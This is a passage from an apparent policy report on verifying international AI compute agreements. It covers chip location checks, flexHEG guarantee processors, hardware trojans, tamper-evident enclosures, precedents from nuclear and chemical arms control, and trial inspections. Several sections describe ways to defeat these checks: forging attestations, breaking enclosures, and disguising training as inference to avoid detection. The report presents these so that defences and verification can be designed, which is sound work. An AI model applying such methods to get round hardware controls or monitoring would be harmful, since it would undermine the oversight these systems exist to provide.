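NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A trade group that includes NVIDIA has called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives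 had agreed privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was possible.

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills likely to be added to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills. Congress had not yet passed the package.

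*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a version of the act in June. Its requirements would apply within a year, and regulators could accept on-site audits or a company's assurances instead of timed signals. It would not direct regulators to require kill switches or hardware changes for location checks, and it would exempt all chips inside the United States. The act could provide experience with location checks, but a mutual agreement would also have to cover American data centers and the chips that Chinese companies design.

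### A separate processor that checks the rules

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would move the checking from the AI chip to a smaller, simpler device attached to it. A guarantee processor examines the AI chip's work, compares it with the agreed rules and signs the result. A secure enclosure around both reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. In the strongest design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The verifier then has less need to understand or trust the AI chip.

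The interlock could encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could join a training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighboring chips would require computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

The most detailed example is a limit on the number of operations in a training run. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's running total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000.

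Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends this list with the data. When A receives the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts for each chip, so the total stays at 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

A prover might try to reset the operation count by loading a half-trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had approved the data or its hash had been on record for three months. A prover limited to 10²⁶ operations per run would then need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations this way.

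FlexHEG could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a run at its limit or requiring a new license every few months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes similar licenses. Foster plans a bill that would require such licenses for advanced chips. But whoever issues the licenses could shut down a rival's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could issue its own licenses while the verifier only observes.

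Changing the rules raises a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if a set number of parties have signed it. Requiring two rivals to both sign would prevent one from imposing a rule on the other, but it would also let either one block a security fix.

They compare four ways of adding these functions:

| Version | Works on chips already in use? | What changes | Main weakness |
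|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, if the machines support confidential computing | The processors that manage the AI chips sign a record of what they run | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Yes, if the parts are reprogrammable | An update adds checks to small processors already in the machine | The part's manufacturer has to sign the update, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
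| Retrofitted hardware | Yes | Engineers replace the network card or plug in a new module | An attacker can disconnect it more easily |
| Built-in hardware | No | The chipmaker adds the parts to a new chip or circuit board | It needs the chipmaker's help and years of preparation |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify, because it already handles traffic between servers. In the newest racks, however, the chips also exchange data over links that bypass the card. An interlock on the card would miss that traffic unless it could also read the chips' memory.

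### The trust problem between rivals

The designer's private key determines which firmware a chip will accept, and the designer normally certifies each chip's own key as well. If the United States used these features to check Huawei chips, it would rely on a Chinese company's signatures. China would have a similar worry about its NVIDIA chips, since an update signed by NVIDIA could copy Chinese models or disable Chinese data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest canceling the designer's key and giving the power of approval to someone else.

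A new key would not help if the hardware itself were compromised. The designer or the factory, which is usually in Taiwan, could add a hidden circuit that leaks the key or falsifies reports. Ordinary tests can miss a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. The chip's own attestation would not rule out tampering either, because malicious firmware can report the hash of a clean version. There is no accepted way to prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden flaw.

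Nuclear arms control had the same problem with much simpler equipment. Inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held warhead material without learning the weapon's design. Engineers developed information barriers, electronics that take a secret radiation measurement and show only a green or red light. The host worried that the device would leak the measurement, and the inspectors worried that the host had rigged it to show green. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency built prototypes between 1996 and 2002 but never put them into use.

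In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described an information barrier for warhead inspections based on the 6502, a simple processor from 1975 that powered early home computers. They reasoned that nobody designing a chip in 1975 would have hidden a way to cheat at such inspections in it. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for people to trace the whole circuit from photographs, while NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 208 billion. This difference in complexity is a strong argument for flexHEG's separate processor, although even that would have to be far more complex than a 6502.

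### Checking a chip that a rival made

One response is to publish the design of the security circuits and keep the rest of the chip secret. Open-source designs for the circuits behind secure boot already exist. The verifier would still have to confirm that the AI chip uses the published circuit, because a dishonest company could include it as a decoy. When Petrie and Aarne proposed flexHEG's guarantee processor, no open design for it existed, and they estimated that creating one would take 10 to 40 person-years.

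Engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. In 2009, seL4 became the first industrial-strength operating system with such a proof for its code. Some of the security logic on NVIDIA's chips appears to have one too. Proofs for complex designs take a lot of work, though Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce that work. But a proof covers only the design, and the manufactured chip may differ from it.

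Inspectors could check what the factory made by picking chips at random, stripping off their layers one at a time and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. If 1% of all the chips had an added circuit, a sample of 300 would probably be enough to expose it, by the same arithmetic as for random checks of records. Destroying 300 chips would cost about $9 million at about $30,000 each, not including the scanning.

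Some chips have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security circuits or working on several chips at once. The next step is to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design, which they list as an open research problem. The chemical sabotage that Cankaya describes might also go undetected under the microscope, although Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a targeted scan could find some such changes.

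Petrie and Aarne also suggest reducing the need to trust any one factory. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions and vote on the result. The security logic could also run on chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A factory would find it hard to sabotage the logic if it did not know where on the chip it would be.

If inspectors found a permanent flaw, the owner might have to replace millions of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with methods that are closer to ready.

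Built-in security features are at stage 2 on the readiness scale, based on the UK pilot and the open-source certificates that Baker and colleagues cite. The developer in the pilot cooperated, so the pilot did not show whether a dishonest owner could hide work. FlexHEG is at stage 1 because Petrie and Aarne describe a design for the full system and a prototype that only measures power. Location checks are also at stage 1 because NVIDIA has a tool but has not shown that it would expose a smuggled chip.

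## Tamper-resistant enclosures and state-level physical attack

The prover keeps chips and monitoring devices in its own buildings for years, so they provide good evidence only if it cannot alter them unnoticed. If the prover extracts a chip's private key, it can use any computer to sign statements in that chip's name about work the chip never did. If it swaps the cables around a power sensor, the sensor will measure the wrong machine. If it bypasses the interlock in a flexHEG device, the guarantee processor will receive only the traffic the prover chooses to send it.

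*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, shows that equipment costing under $1,000 can break the attestation of current server chips. An attacker can then pass NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running work without its protections. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these security features, so users have to trust whoever runs the machine. Several blockchain services have responded by checking that the machines are in secure buildings. A verifier that distrusts the owner can't rely on the owner's assurance that a building is secure, so it needs a tamper-resistant enclosure, a building it can watch, or both.

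### Resisting, revealing and responding

A tamper-resistant device, such as one in a thick steel case, makes an attack slower and more expensive. A tamper-evident device, such as a server cabinet with numbered seals, lets an inspector see afterwards that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Tamper evidence is also simpler to build than tamper response, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Tamper response becomes necessary when detecting tampering at the next inspection would be too late. An attacker who wants model weights needs to succeed only once, and a state that has openly left the agreement and wants to strip the limits from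 its chips will not be deterred by evidence of tampering.

### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The classic method is a mesh, a thin wire that winds back and forth across the case so that anyone who drills or cuts through will disturb it. A circuit measures the wire's resistance, or its capacitance (how much electric charge it holds), and raises an alarm if the reading changes. *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, a 2026 talk at the GPN24 conference, surveyed about 30 devices with meshes because manufacturers publish little about how they build them.

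*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a cheap circuit that gets more information from the same wire. It sends a short pulse along the wire and records the echoes, which give a detailed profile instead of a single number. According to Hackaday, the circuit can detect a measuring probe touching the wire and can tell apart two copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply replace the mesh with a new one. Bypassing it is still possible, but would take great skill and some custom equipment.

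In a tamper-responsive device, a battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne list additional sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. When a sensor trips, the device erases its keys. Each device could also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know to investigate if the signal stops.

Erasing keys protects secrets, but the owner might still be able to use the chip. Some researchers therefore propose destroying it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a trial, partly funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on an older NVIDIA chip. Some setups destroyed the chip and others left it intact.

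False alarms limit how drastic the response to suspected tampering can be. Suppose a site has 1,400 racks of 72 chips, and each rack's enclosure averages one false alarm every ten years. The site would have 140 false alarms a year, or one every two to three days. If each one destroyed a rack's chips, at $30,000 per chip, the owner would lose about $300 million a year. If each one erased keys instead, the site would need only an inspection and some downtime.

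Battery-backed enclosures also have drawbacks that have slowed their adoption, according to Immler, Obermaier and colleagues. One alternative is to derive a secret key from the enclosure itself. No two meshes are manufactured exactly alike, so a circuit can measure their tiny differences in capacitance each time the machine starts and calculate the key from them. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The machine does not have to store the key while it is off, and drilling through the mesh permanently changes the capacitance, which destroys the key.

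Temperature and other conditions also change the capacitance. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the circuit must correct for these harmless changes without also correcting for those caused by an attack. If it can repair errors in 5% of the readings, an attacker who disturbs only 3% of them still gets the key. Petrie and Aarne add that calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key disables the chip only if the key protects something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Even then, a single leaked copy of that firmware might unlock every chip.

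A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, whereas a radio signal can fill a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a transmitter and receiver that record how a signal bounces inside the case and raise an alarm if the pattern shifts. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), the method can detect needles less than a millimeter thick, and owners can add it to existing servers. The original design assumed that attackers could not predict how their actions would affect the signal, but the 2025 paper argues that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the server to find out. Petrie and Aarne point out that the prototype's tests used only metal probes.

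In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) spin the mesh around the device at high speed, so an attacker has to work on a moving target. Motion sensors detect any attempt to stop it. This would be easier for a small module that holds keys than for a rack full of cables and pipes.

Electrical measurements can show whether someone has changed a circuit board, because adding or removing a component changes how the board's power wiring responds at particular frequencies (*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, 2023). Inspectors would normally need an untouched board for comparison, but *Parasitic Circus* (2024) compares the measurements with a simulation of the design. In one experiment, a board with three capacitors (small parts that steady the voltage) scored 30 for difference from its own simulated design. Boards with no capacitors, or with five or more,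 scored above 1,200. But a board missing only one capacitor scored 33, so the test could barely detect the smallest change.

### Bank security modules and AI racks

Banks already rely on tamper-responsive hardware. They keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in security modules, which are often cards that plug into a server. The US government standard FIPS 140 rates such modules on four levels. In outline, the physical requirements are:

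| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | Keys erased when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Intrusion detected from any direction, with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures |

*Anti-Tamper Radio* compares a lower-rated module, which has a switch under its cover, with IBM's 4767, a level 4 card that has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. The IBM card erases its keys if the mesh or sensors detect an attack.

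In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although attackers had broken an older IBM model. The makers reveal little about their defenses, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the devices would withstand a state. Certification also means passing a fixed set of tests, whereas a state could spend years attacking one product.

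An AI rack is harder to enclose than a card, mainly because of heat. An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 can give off about 86 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall goes around the plate, the coolant pipes have to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing one loop of coolant inside the enclosure and transferring its heat to a second loop at the wall.

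Racks also need repairs, and each repair is a chance to tamper. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a 72-chip rack would have a fault about once a month, though not every fault needs a repair. To reduce repairs, the owner could seal spare chips inside and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler for NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, whose chips connect through central switches, than for Google's chips, which pass data across a grid that one failure can disrupt.

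### From a chip to a whole site

Larger enclosures are easier to design but harder to keep closed. The table draws on *Verification for International AI Governance* and on Petrie and Aarne, and the last column applies Meta's fault rate:

| What is enclosed | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Average time between faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Tampering requires advanced tools | The chipmaker has to help, and heat has to escape | 6 years |
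| A server or rack | One gateway can record everything that enters or leaves | Inspectors have to watch repairs | 9 months for 8 chips, 1 month for 72 |
| A room-sized container | The owner can keep its location secret | It has to return to a shared facility for repairs | 3 days for 720 chips |
| A whole site | Staff can repair machines without breaking the outer boundary | There are many people and hiding places to watch | 30 minutes for 100,000 chips |

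The Oxford report proposes the container as a speculative option for military AI. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility before the owner took it away. The container would stay in digital contact with the verifier, and the owner would have to bring it back if contact failed for longer than an agreed time. But the container's sensors could reveal its location. For example, if the verifier caused a small earthquake, it might work out where the container was based on when the sensors detected the vibration.

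Transmitters keep getting smaller, which creates a different problem for whole sites. To show that data leaves only through monitored cables, the prover would have to show that nothing else in the building can transmit and that nobody can bring in a transmitter. The Oxford report suggests placing one boundary inside another, so that smuggled data would have to get past both a rack's gateway and the site's.

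Random inspections are also much weaker if a violation requires only one altered device, such as one that can read all the unencrypted data inside a rack.

### Why guards and cameras help

An owner that can take an enclosure to a laboratory can spend months attacking it. In a monitored building, an attacker has to get tools past the guards, avoid the cameras and finish quickly. The enclosure then has to resist only until someone notices the attack, which is much easier than resisting for months.

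Cankaya therefore treats physical monitoring as essential, with seals and PUFs as additional layers. Guards and cameras would track who enters and which devices they touch. The verifier's sensors would check for suspicious radio signals or sounds and transmit only an alarm. To make bribery or collusion harder, the prover could insist that inspectors come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. According to the Oxford report, such monitoring can detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute.

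Even weak seals can be useful in such a building. Suppose an attacker can open and reseal a rack without leaving a trace nine times out of ten. The chance of doing this to 30 racks, which hold about 2,000 chips, is 0.9 to the power of 30, or 4%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but Cankaya warns that a state could practice on a replica until its method was reliable, and the method might then work on all 30.

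The value of guards also depends on their independence from the prover. If the prover hires all of them and controls the camera footage, the verifier gains very little.

### What RAND says can be built today

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites that would protect AI models from the most capable states. The design separates each site's systems into isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Mathematical proofs would check the most important components. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such sites now, but with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin.

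This is encouraging for the components, but the design protects an owner's model from outsiders, while an agreement also has to guard against the owner. Both states would have to inspect the diodes and monitor the staff. The design covers only inference, so it does not show how to secure a large training cluster.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the same level of protection, including shielded enclosures for racks. It also requires designers to specify a chip's tamper protection before they finalize its design. It is too late to do this for chips already in use, so they will depend more heavily on enclosures and guards.

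### How far testing has come

The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that are meant to stop attackers from modifying chips, stealing model weights or disabling governance features. It has recruited engineers to design and prototype the sensors, but there are no public results from an independent attack on its product. University groups have published more evidence, but mostly on individual parts such as meshes. At the AViD workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware.

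The chips themselves offer some resistance to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a state that openly attacks chips in its possession, and notes that the circuits on advanced chips are too small for most common editing tools to modify. Because a state might have better tools, the paper also suggests spreading many security circuits across the chip and adding an enclosure.

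No one has published a test of an enclosure for AI hardware against attackers with a state's skill and resources. Such a test would be demanding, since the top level on RAND's scale of attackers is an operation with roughly 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that takes $100 million to develop but then costs $1,000 per rack is a much greater threat to an agreement than one that costs $1 million every time.

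A useful test would need:

- **A realistic target.** The enclosure should surround a working rack at full power, with coolant flowing and staff making ordinary repairs.
- **Well-equipped attackers.** They should be independent of the manufacturer and have the full design, specialist laboratories, months of time and several copies to practice on.
- **Detailed results.** The report should give the time and cost of the first successful attack and of each repetition, along with the number of false alarms during normal use.

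Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they recommend attack tests by outsiders. Finding skilled enough attackers may be harder, because governments are unlikely to publish their best methods. The Oxford report suggests that rival states' engineers could develop and test equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. It also suggests publishing the designs and offering large prizes to anyone who finds a flaw. Prizes would attract skilled outsiders, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it later.

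### Whether a risk of detection is enough

Cankaya's MIRI paper says that full protection against a highly capable adversary is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)". It adds that an agreement might not need full protection, because a covert adversary has to stay hidden on every attempt, and several imperfect layers could make tampering too risky. Participants in the AViD workshop also thought that layered defenses and tamper detection could raise the costs for covert attackers.

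This is a good answer when cheating means altering many machines and keeping them altered for months, because each machine adds to the risk of being caught. It is less convincing for theft, because a spy who copies a model's weights keeps them even if inspectors find the broken seal the next day. It also does not apply to a state that openly leaves the agreement. Limits that must remain in force after a withdrawal would need chips that reliably disable themselves.

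Enclosures for AI hardware are at stage 2 on the readiness scale, based on Götte and Scheuermann's mesh measurements and the tests of anti-tamper radio. Level 4 bank modules are mature products but are much smaller and cooler than an AI rack. Reaching stage 3 would take a published trial of a complete enclosure around a working rack.

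## Trial inspections and joint exercises

Nobody has published a trial of a complete verification system in a working AI data center. Laboratory tests measure one device under controlled conditions, usually with staff who want it to work. A trial would test the system under the conditions it would face in an agreement, with a busy site, safety rules, repairs, and two groups of people with different interests.

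Trial inspections and joint exercises can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Ordinary work at a site can set off alarms that did not go off in the laboratory. Hosts and inspectors may disagree about which rooms inspectors can enter. Inspectors can also work out a secret by combining details that are harmless on their own.

Written procedures can prove unworkable too. In 1997, inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter to one of the first Chemical Weapons Convention inspections in the United States. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* reports that American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby store, because it would not have been approved equipment. Officials also turned back equipment because the name on its sealing tape differed from the one on the approved list. A rehearsal could have settled both disputes beforehand.

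### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They then disagreed for years about how to verify it, which held up ratification. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help resolve the dispute. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the solution, in which each country would explode one device at its own test site and both countries would measure each explosion.

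The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, according to a US statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosive. After the second test, the US government declared the method effective and nonintrusive and said that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

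The comparison allowed the two sides to agree on a verification protocol, and they ratified the treaty on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Better relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 must also have helped. The experiment tested how well each side could measure an explosion that both knew about, so it did not show whether either could detect cheating. In an AI version, American and Chinese equipment could monitor the same training run, with both sides knowing the true number of operations.

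### Rehearsals for chemical inspections

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted the treaty to let inspectors into private chemical plants and, on request, almost any military site. Before they finished it, several countries tested draft rules at their own facilities.

West Germany held a one-day trial on 9 February 1989, with government experts playing the international inspectors. They had visited two weeks earlier to agree on the details. The plant resembled an AI cluster in one respect, since the same equipment could do permitted or forbidden work. It made a monitored chemical for a few weeks a year and about 30 other products the rest of the time. The report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989) describes how the company protected its secrets:

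- Quantity records stayed locked up at the plant, where inspectors could consult them.
- The company covered the names of suppliers and customers.
- Inspectors never saw the temperatures, pressures and other reaction conditions.

The five inspectors compared purchases of raw material with production, stocks and sales, and tested samples for banned chemicals. The quantities matched the declaration and the tests found no banned chemicals. But the company could have made the same chemical elsewhere in its much larger complex. The report therefore concludes that accounting for quantities beyond the inspected unit can be better evidence than a technical inspection of the unit itself. For AI, the equivalent would be to account for a company's total computing power as well as inspecting one cluster.

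British trials at military sites went less smoothly at first. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, reports that inspectors had to argue for every bit of access, and grew more suspicious when a building they had argued to enter turned out to be empty. In response, the hosts invented random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers. At a nuclear weapons plant, they divided one building into about 40 zones and offered access to up to 20% of them. They also covered sensitive objects, and the inspectors, who included a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for.

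Cooper argues that letting inspectors choose zones freely practically ruled out chemical weapons in any zone. Whether it did depends on how many zones a violation would need. Inspectors who pick eight of 40 zones have a 92% chance of finding a violation spread over ten zones, but only a 20% chance if it fits into one. The same method would work better against a large training run than against a single rack of misused chips.

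The trials influenced the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows hosts to use random selective access and to cover sensitive equipment, but they must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they kept hidden serves no prohibited purpose. Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that East Germany had proposed a step-by-step approach of this kind and that the United States tested it in two trials.

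AI inspectors could not copy these rules unchanged. The treaty gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into a site. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits for vehicles. But from the exits they would not see a data center operator wipe its drives, which could take only hours, or send a model out through a cable.

### Norway plays a nuclear power

The United Kingdom and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. They swapped roles to avoid revealing real secrets. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear power with ten old bombs, and British inspectors played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement over several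 days.

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) is unusually frank about what went wrong:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal.
- The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
- Many details that both sides thought they had settled in December needed new negotiations in June.
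- The hosts realized that answers to separate requests could add up to a secret. The report suggests agreeing to requests only in principle until the inspectors have made them all.

The two countries had jointly designed an information barrier, a device that shows only a green or red light. It correctly showed green all four times. But it could not establish that the object was the declared bomb, because it detected only the type of radioactive material. An AI inspector would have a similar problem if the prover presented a harmless model and claimed it was the one in use.

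Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the report calls obvious weaknesses. The report also notes that nobody had a way to measure that confidence. In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, by contrast, participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Participants' confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well an inspection worked, which is a good reason to plant violations and count how many the inspectors find.

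In 2010 the United Kingdom took its turn as Torland and hosted a visit that focused more on how safety and security rules affect inspections, according to slides published by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2016). The exercises had no treaty text to change, but the equipment improved. By 2015 the partners had developed the information barrier to check whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative* (2015).

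### Searching for a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will allow inspectors to search for the site of a suspected explosion only once it is in force, so the organization preparing for it, the CTBTO, has had to practice. It held its first full field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008. It then tested individual methods in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan, including infrared sensors for aircraft and communications that the inspected state could not intercept, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*.

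The second full exercise, in Jordan, ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014. In its scenario, the fictional state of Maridia was accused of carrying out a nuclear test. The treaty allows up to 40 inspectors to search an area of 1,000 square kilometers. The exercise involved four years of preparation and 150 tonnes of equipment (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014), and more than 250 experts from about 50 countries took part in some way (Labak, Chiappini and colleagues, 2016).

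John Walker, who led the evaluation, told Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) that the exercise was a success on its own terms and clearly better than the one in Kazakhstan. But the mountains near the Dead Sea limited the sensors that detect aftershocks in ways the smaller exercises had not revealed. The head of the CTBTO said it was now "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion, but a single search in one landscape can't establish a detection rate.

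### Lucid's testbed

The closest AI equivalent is a project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The startup is adding monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs its own clusters. While the servers continue their normal work, the equipment will check claims about where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it, and which model is loaded.

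In each server, a small security processor starts first, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. The chips attest to their software and model. A programmable network card limits traffic and records measurements of it, but not its contents. Another computer compares all this with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Because the checks overlap, an attacker should have to defeat more than one.

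Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. The institute's attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Because the institute also hosts the machines, its attackers should have much the same access as a cheating owner. Both sides agree before testing begins on the rules for publishing the results, including failures.

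Lucid's targets are to:

- estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%;
- detect chips that someone has moved without permission;
- detect network traffic above the approved limits;
- fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find.

The 10% target is loose because Clymer's thresholds for slowing frontier training assume that a developer hides 5% of its chips, and a 10% margin could conceal that many. The targets also set no limit on false alarms, and the institute should add one to its test plan.

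Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The project is due to last 18 months and had published no results by early December 2026. Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo, which is building its own pilot, that nobody had started to test recomputation in this way.

### How to run an exercise in a data center

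The earlier exercises suggest a procedure that a company or government could follow now, with whatever equipment it has:

1. **Choose one claim.** "This cluster only ran models and trained none" is a good start. The two teams write down exactly what would count as a violation, and which machines and dates the claim covers.
2. **Agree on what inspectors may learn.** The teams list what inspectors can see, copy and take away. The prover uses a dummy model with invented secrets, such as an unusual number of layers, so that a leak does no harm and the referee can measure it.
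3. **Plant known violations.** An independent referee picks the times and machines at random, and the prover's team carries out the violations and disguises them as well as it can. The referee also plants innocent oddities, such as a failed chip or a software update.
4. **Measure the errors.** The referee counts missed violations separately for each disguise, along with false alarms and any secrets that the inspectors worked out. The teams also record every dispute over access and how long it took to settle.
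5. **Swap roles.** The inspectors become the prover and try to exploit the weaknesses they noticed. Each team then has to live with the demands it made of the other.
6. **Publish.** The teams settle the rules before they start, as at Lucid's testbed. They might delay the details of an attack until engineers have fixed the flaw, but not the fact that it succeeded.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real trial. Suppose that inspectors monitor 20 servers for 30 days and judge each server once a day, making 600 judgments. The referee has planted hidden training in 60 of them, using three disguises:

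| What the server did that day | Judgments | Flagged by inspectors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a disguise beyond a false job name | 20 | 20 | 0% missed |
| Trained in short bursts between users' requests | 20 | 18 | 10% missed |
| Trained while imitating the power use of inference | 20 | 13 | 35% missed |
| Only permitted work | 540 | 27 | 5% false alarms |

The inspectors caught 51 of the 60 violations (85%), but only 13 of the 20 that used the most effective disguise (65%). The lower rate is the one that matters, because a real cheat would choose that disguise. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way would take about 90 attempts with that disguise.

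A violation lasting five server-days would have a 99.5% chance of being detected if each day carried an independent 65% chance. The daily chances are probably not independent, since a disguise that works one day may well work the next. The referee should therefore let the prover repeat its most successful disguise for several days in a row.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem at full scale. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, so a 5% rate would mean 625 false alarms a day. If the inspectors followed up each alarm by rerunning some of the server's declared work, and this cleared 26 of the 27 innocent cases, false alarms at the larger site would fall to about 23 a day. The referee would have to check how many real violations the follow-up also cleared.

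About two-thirds of the alarms in this example are genuine, but only because the referee planted violations in a tenth of the cases. If one server-day in 1,000 broke the rules at the larger site, and violators used the best disguise, inspectors would catch about eight violations a day among more than 600 false alarms. Reporting only this example's share of genuine alarms would make the system look far better than it is.

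Finally, suppose the dummy model had ten invented secrets and the inspectors correctly named four of them from power readings, job lengths and conversations with staff. If no single record revealed any of the four, the teams would know they had to limit what inspectors could combine. The hosts in Norway noticed the same danger, that inspectors could learn secrets by combining information.

### Who could go first

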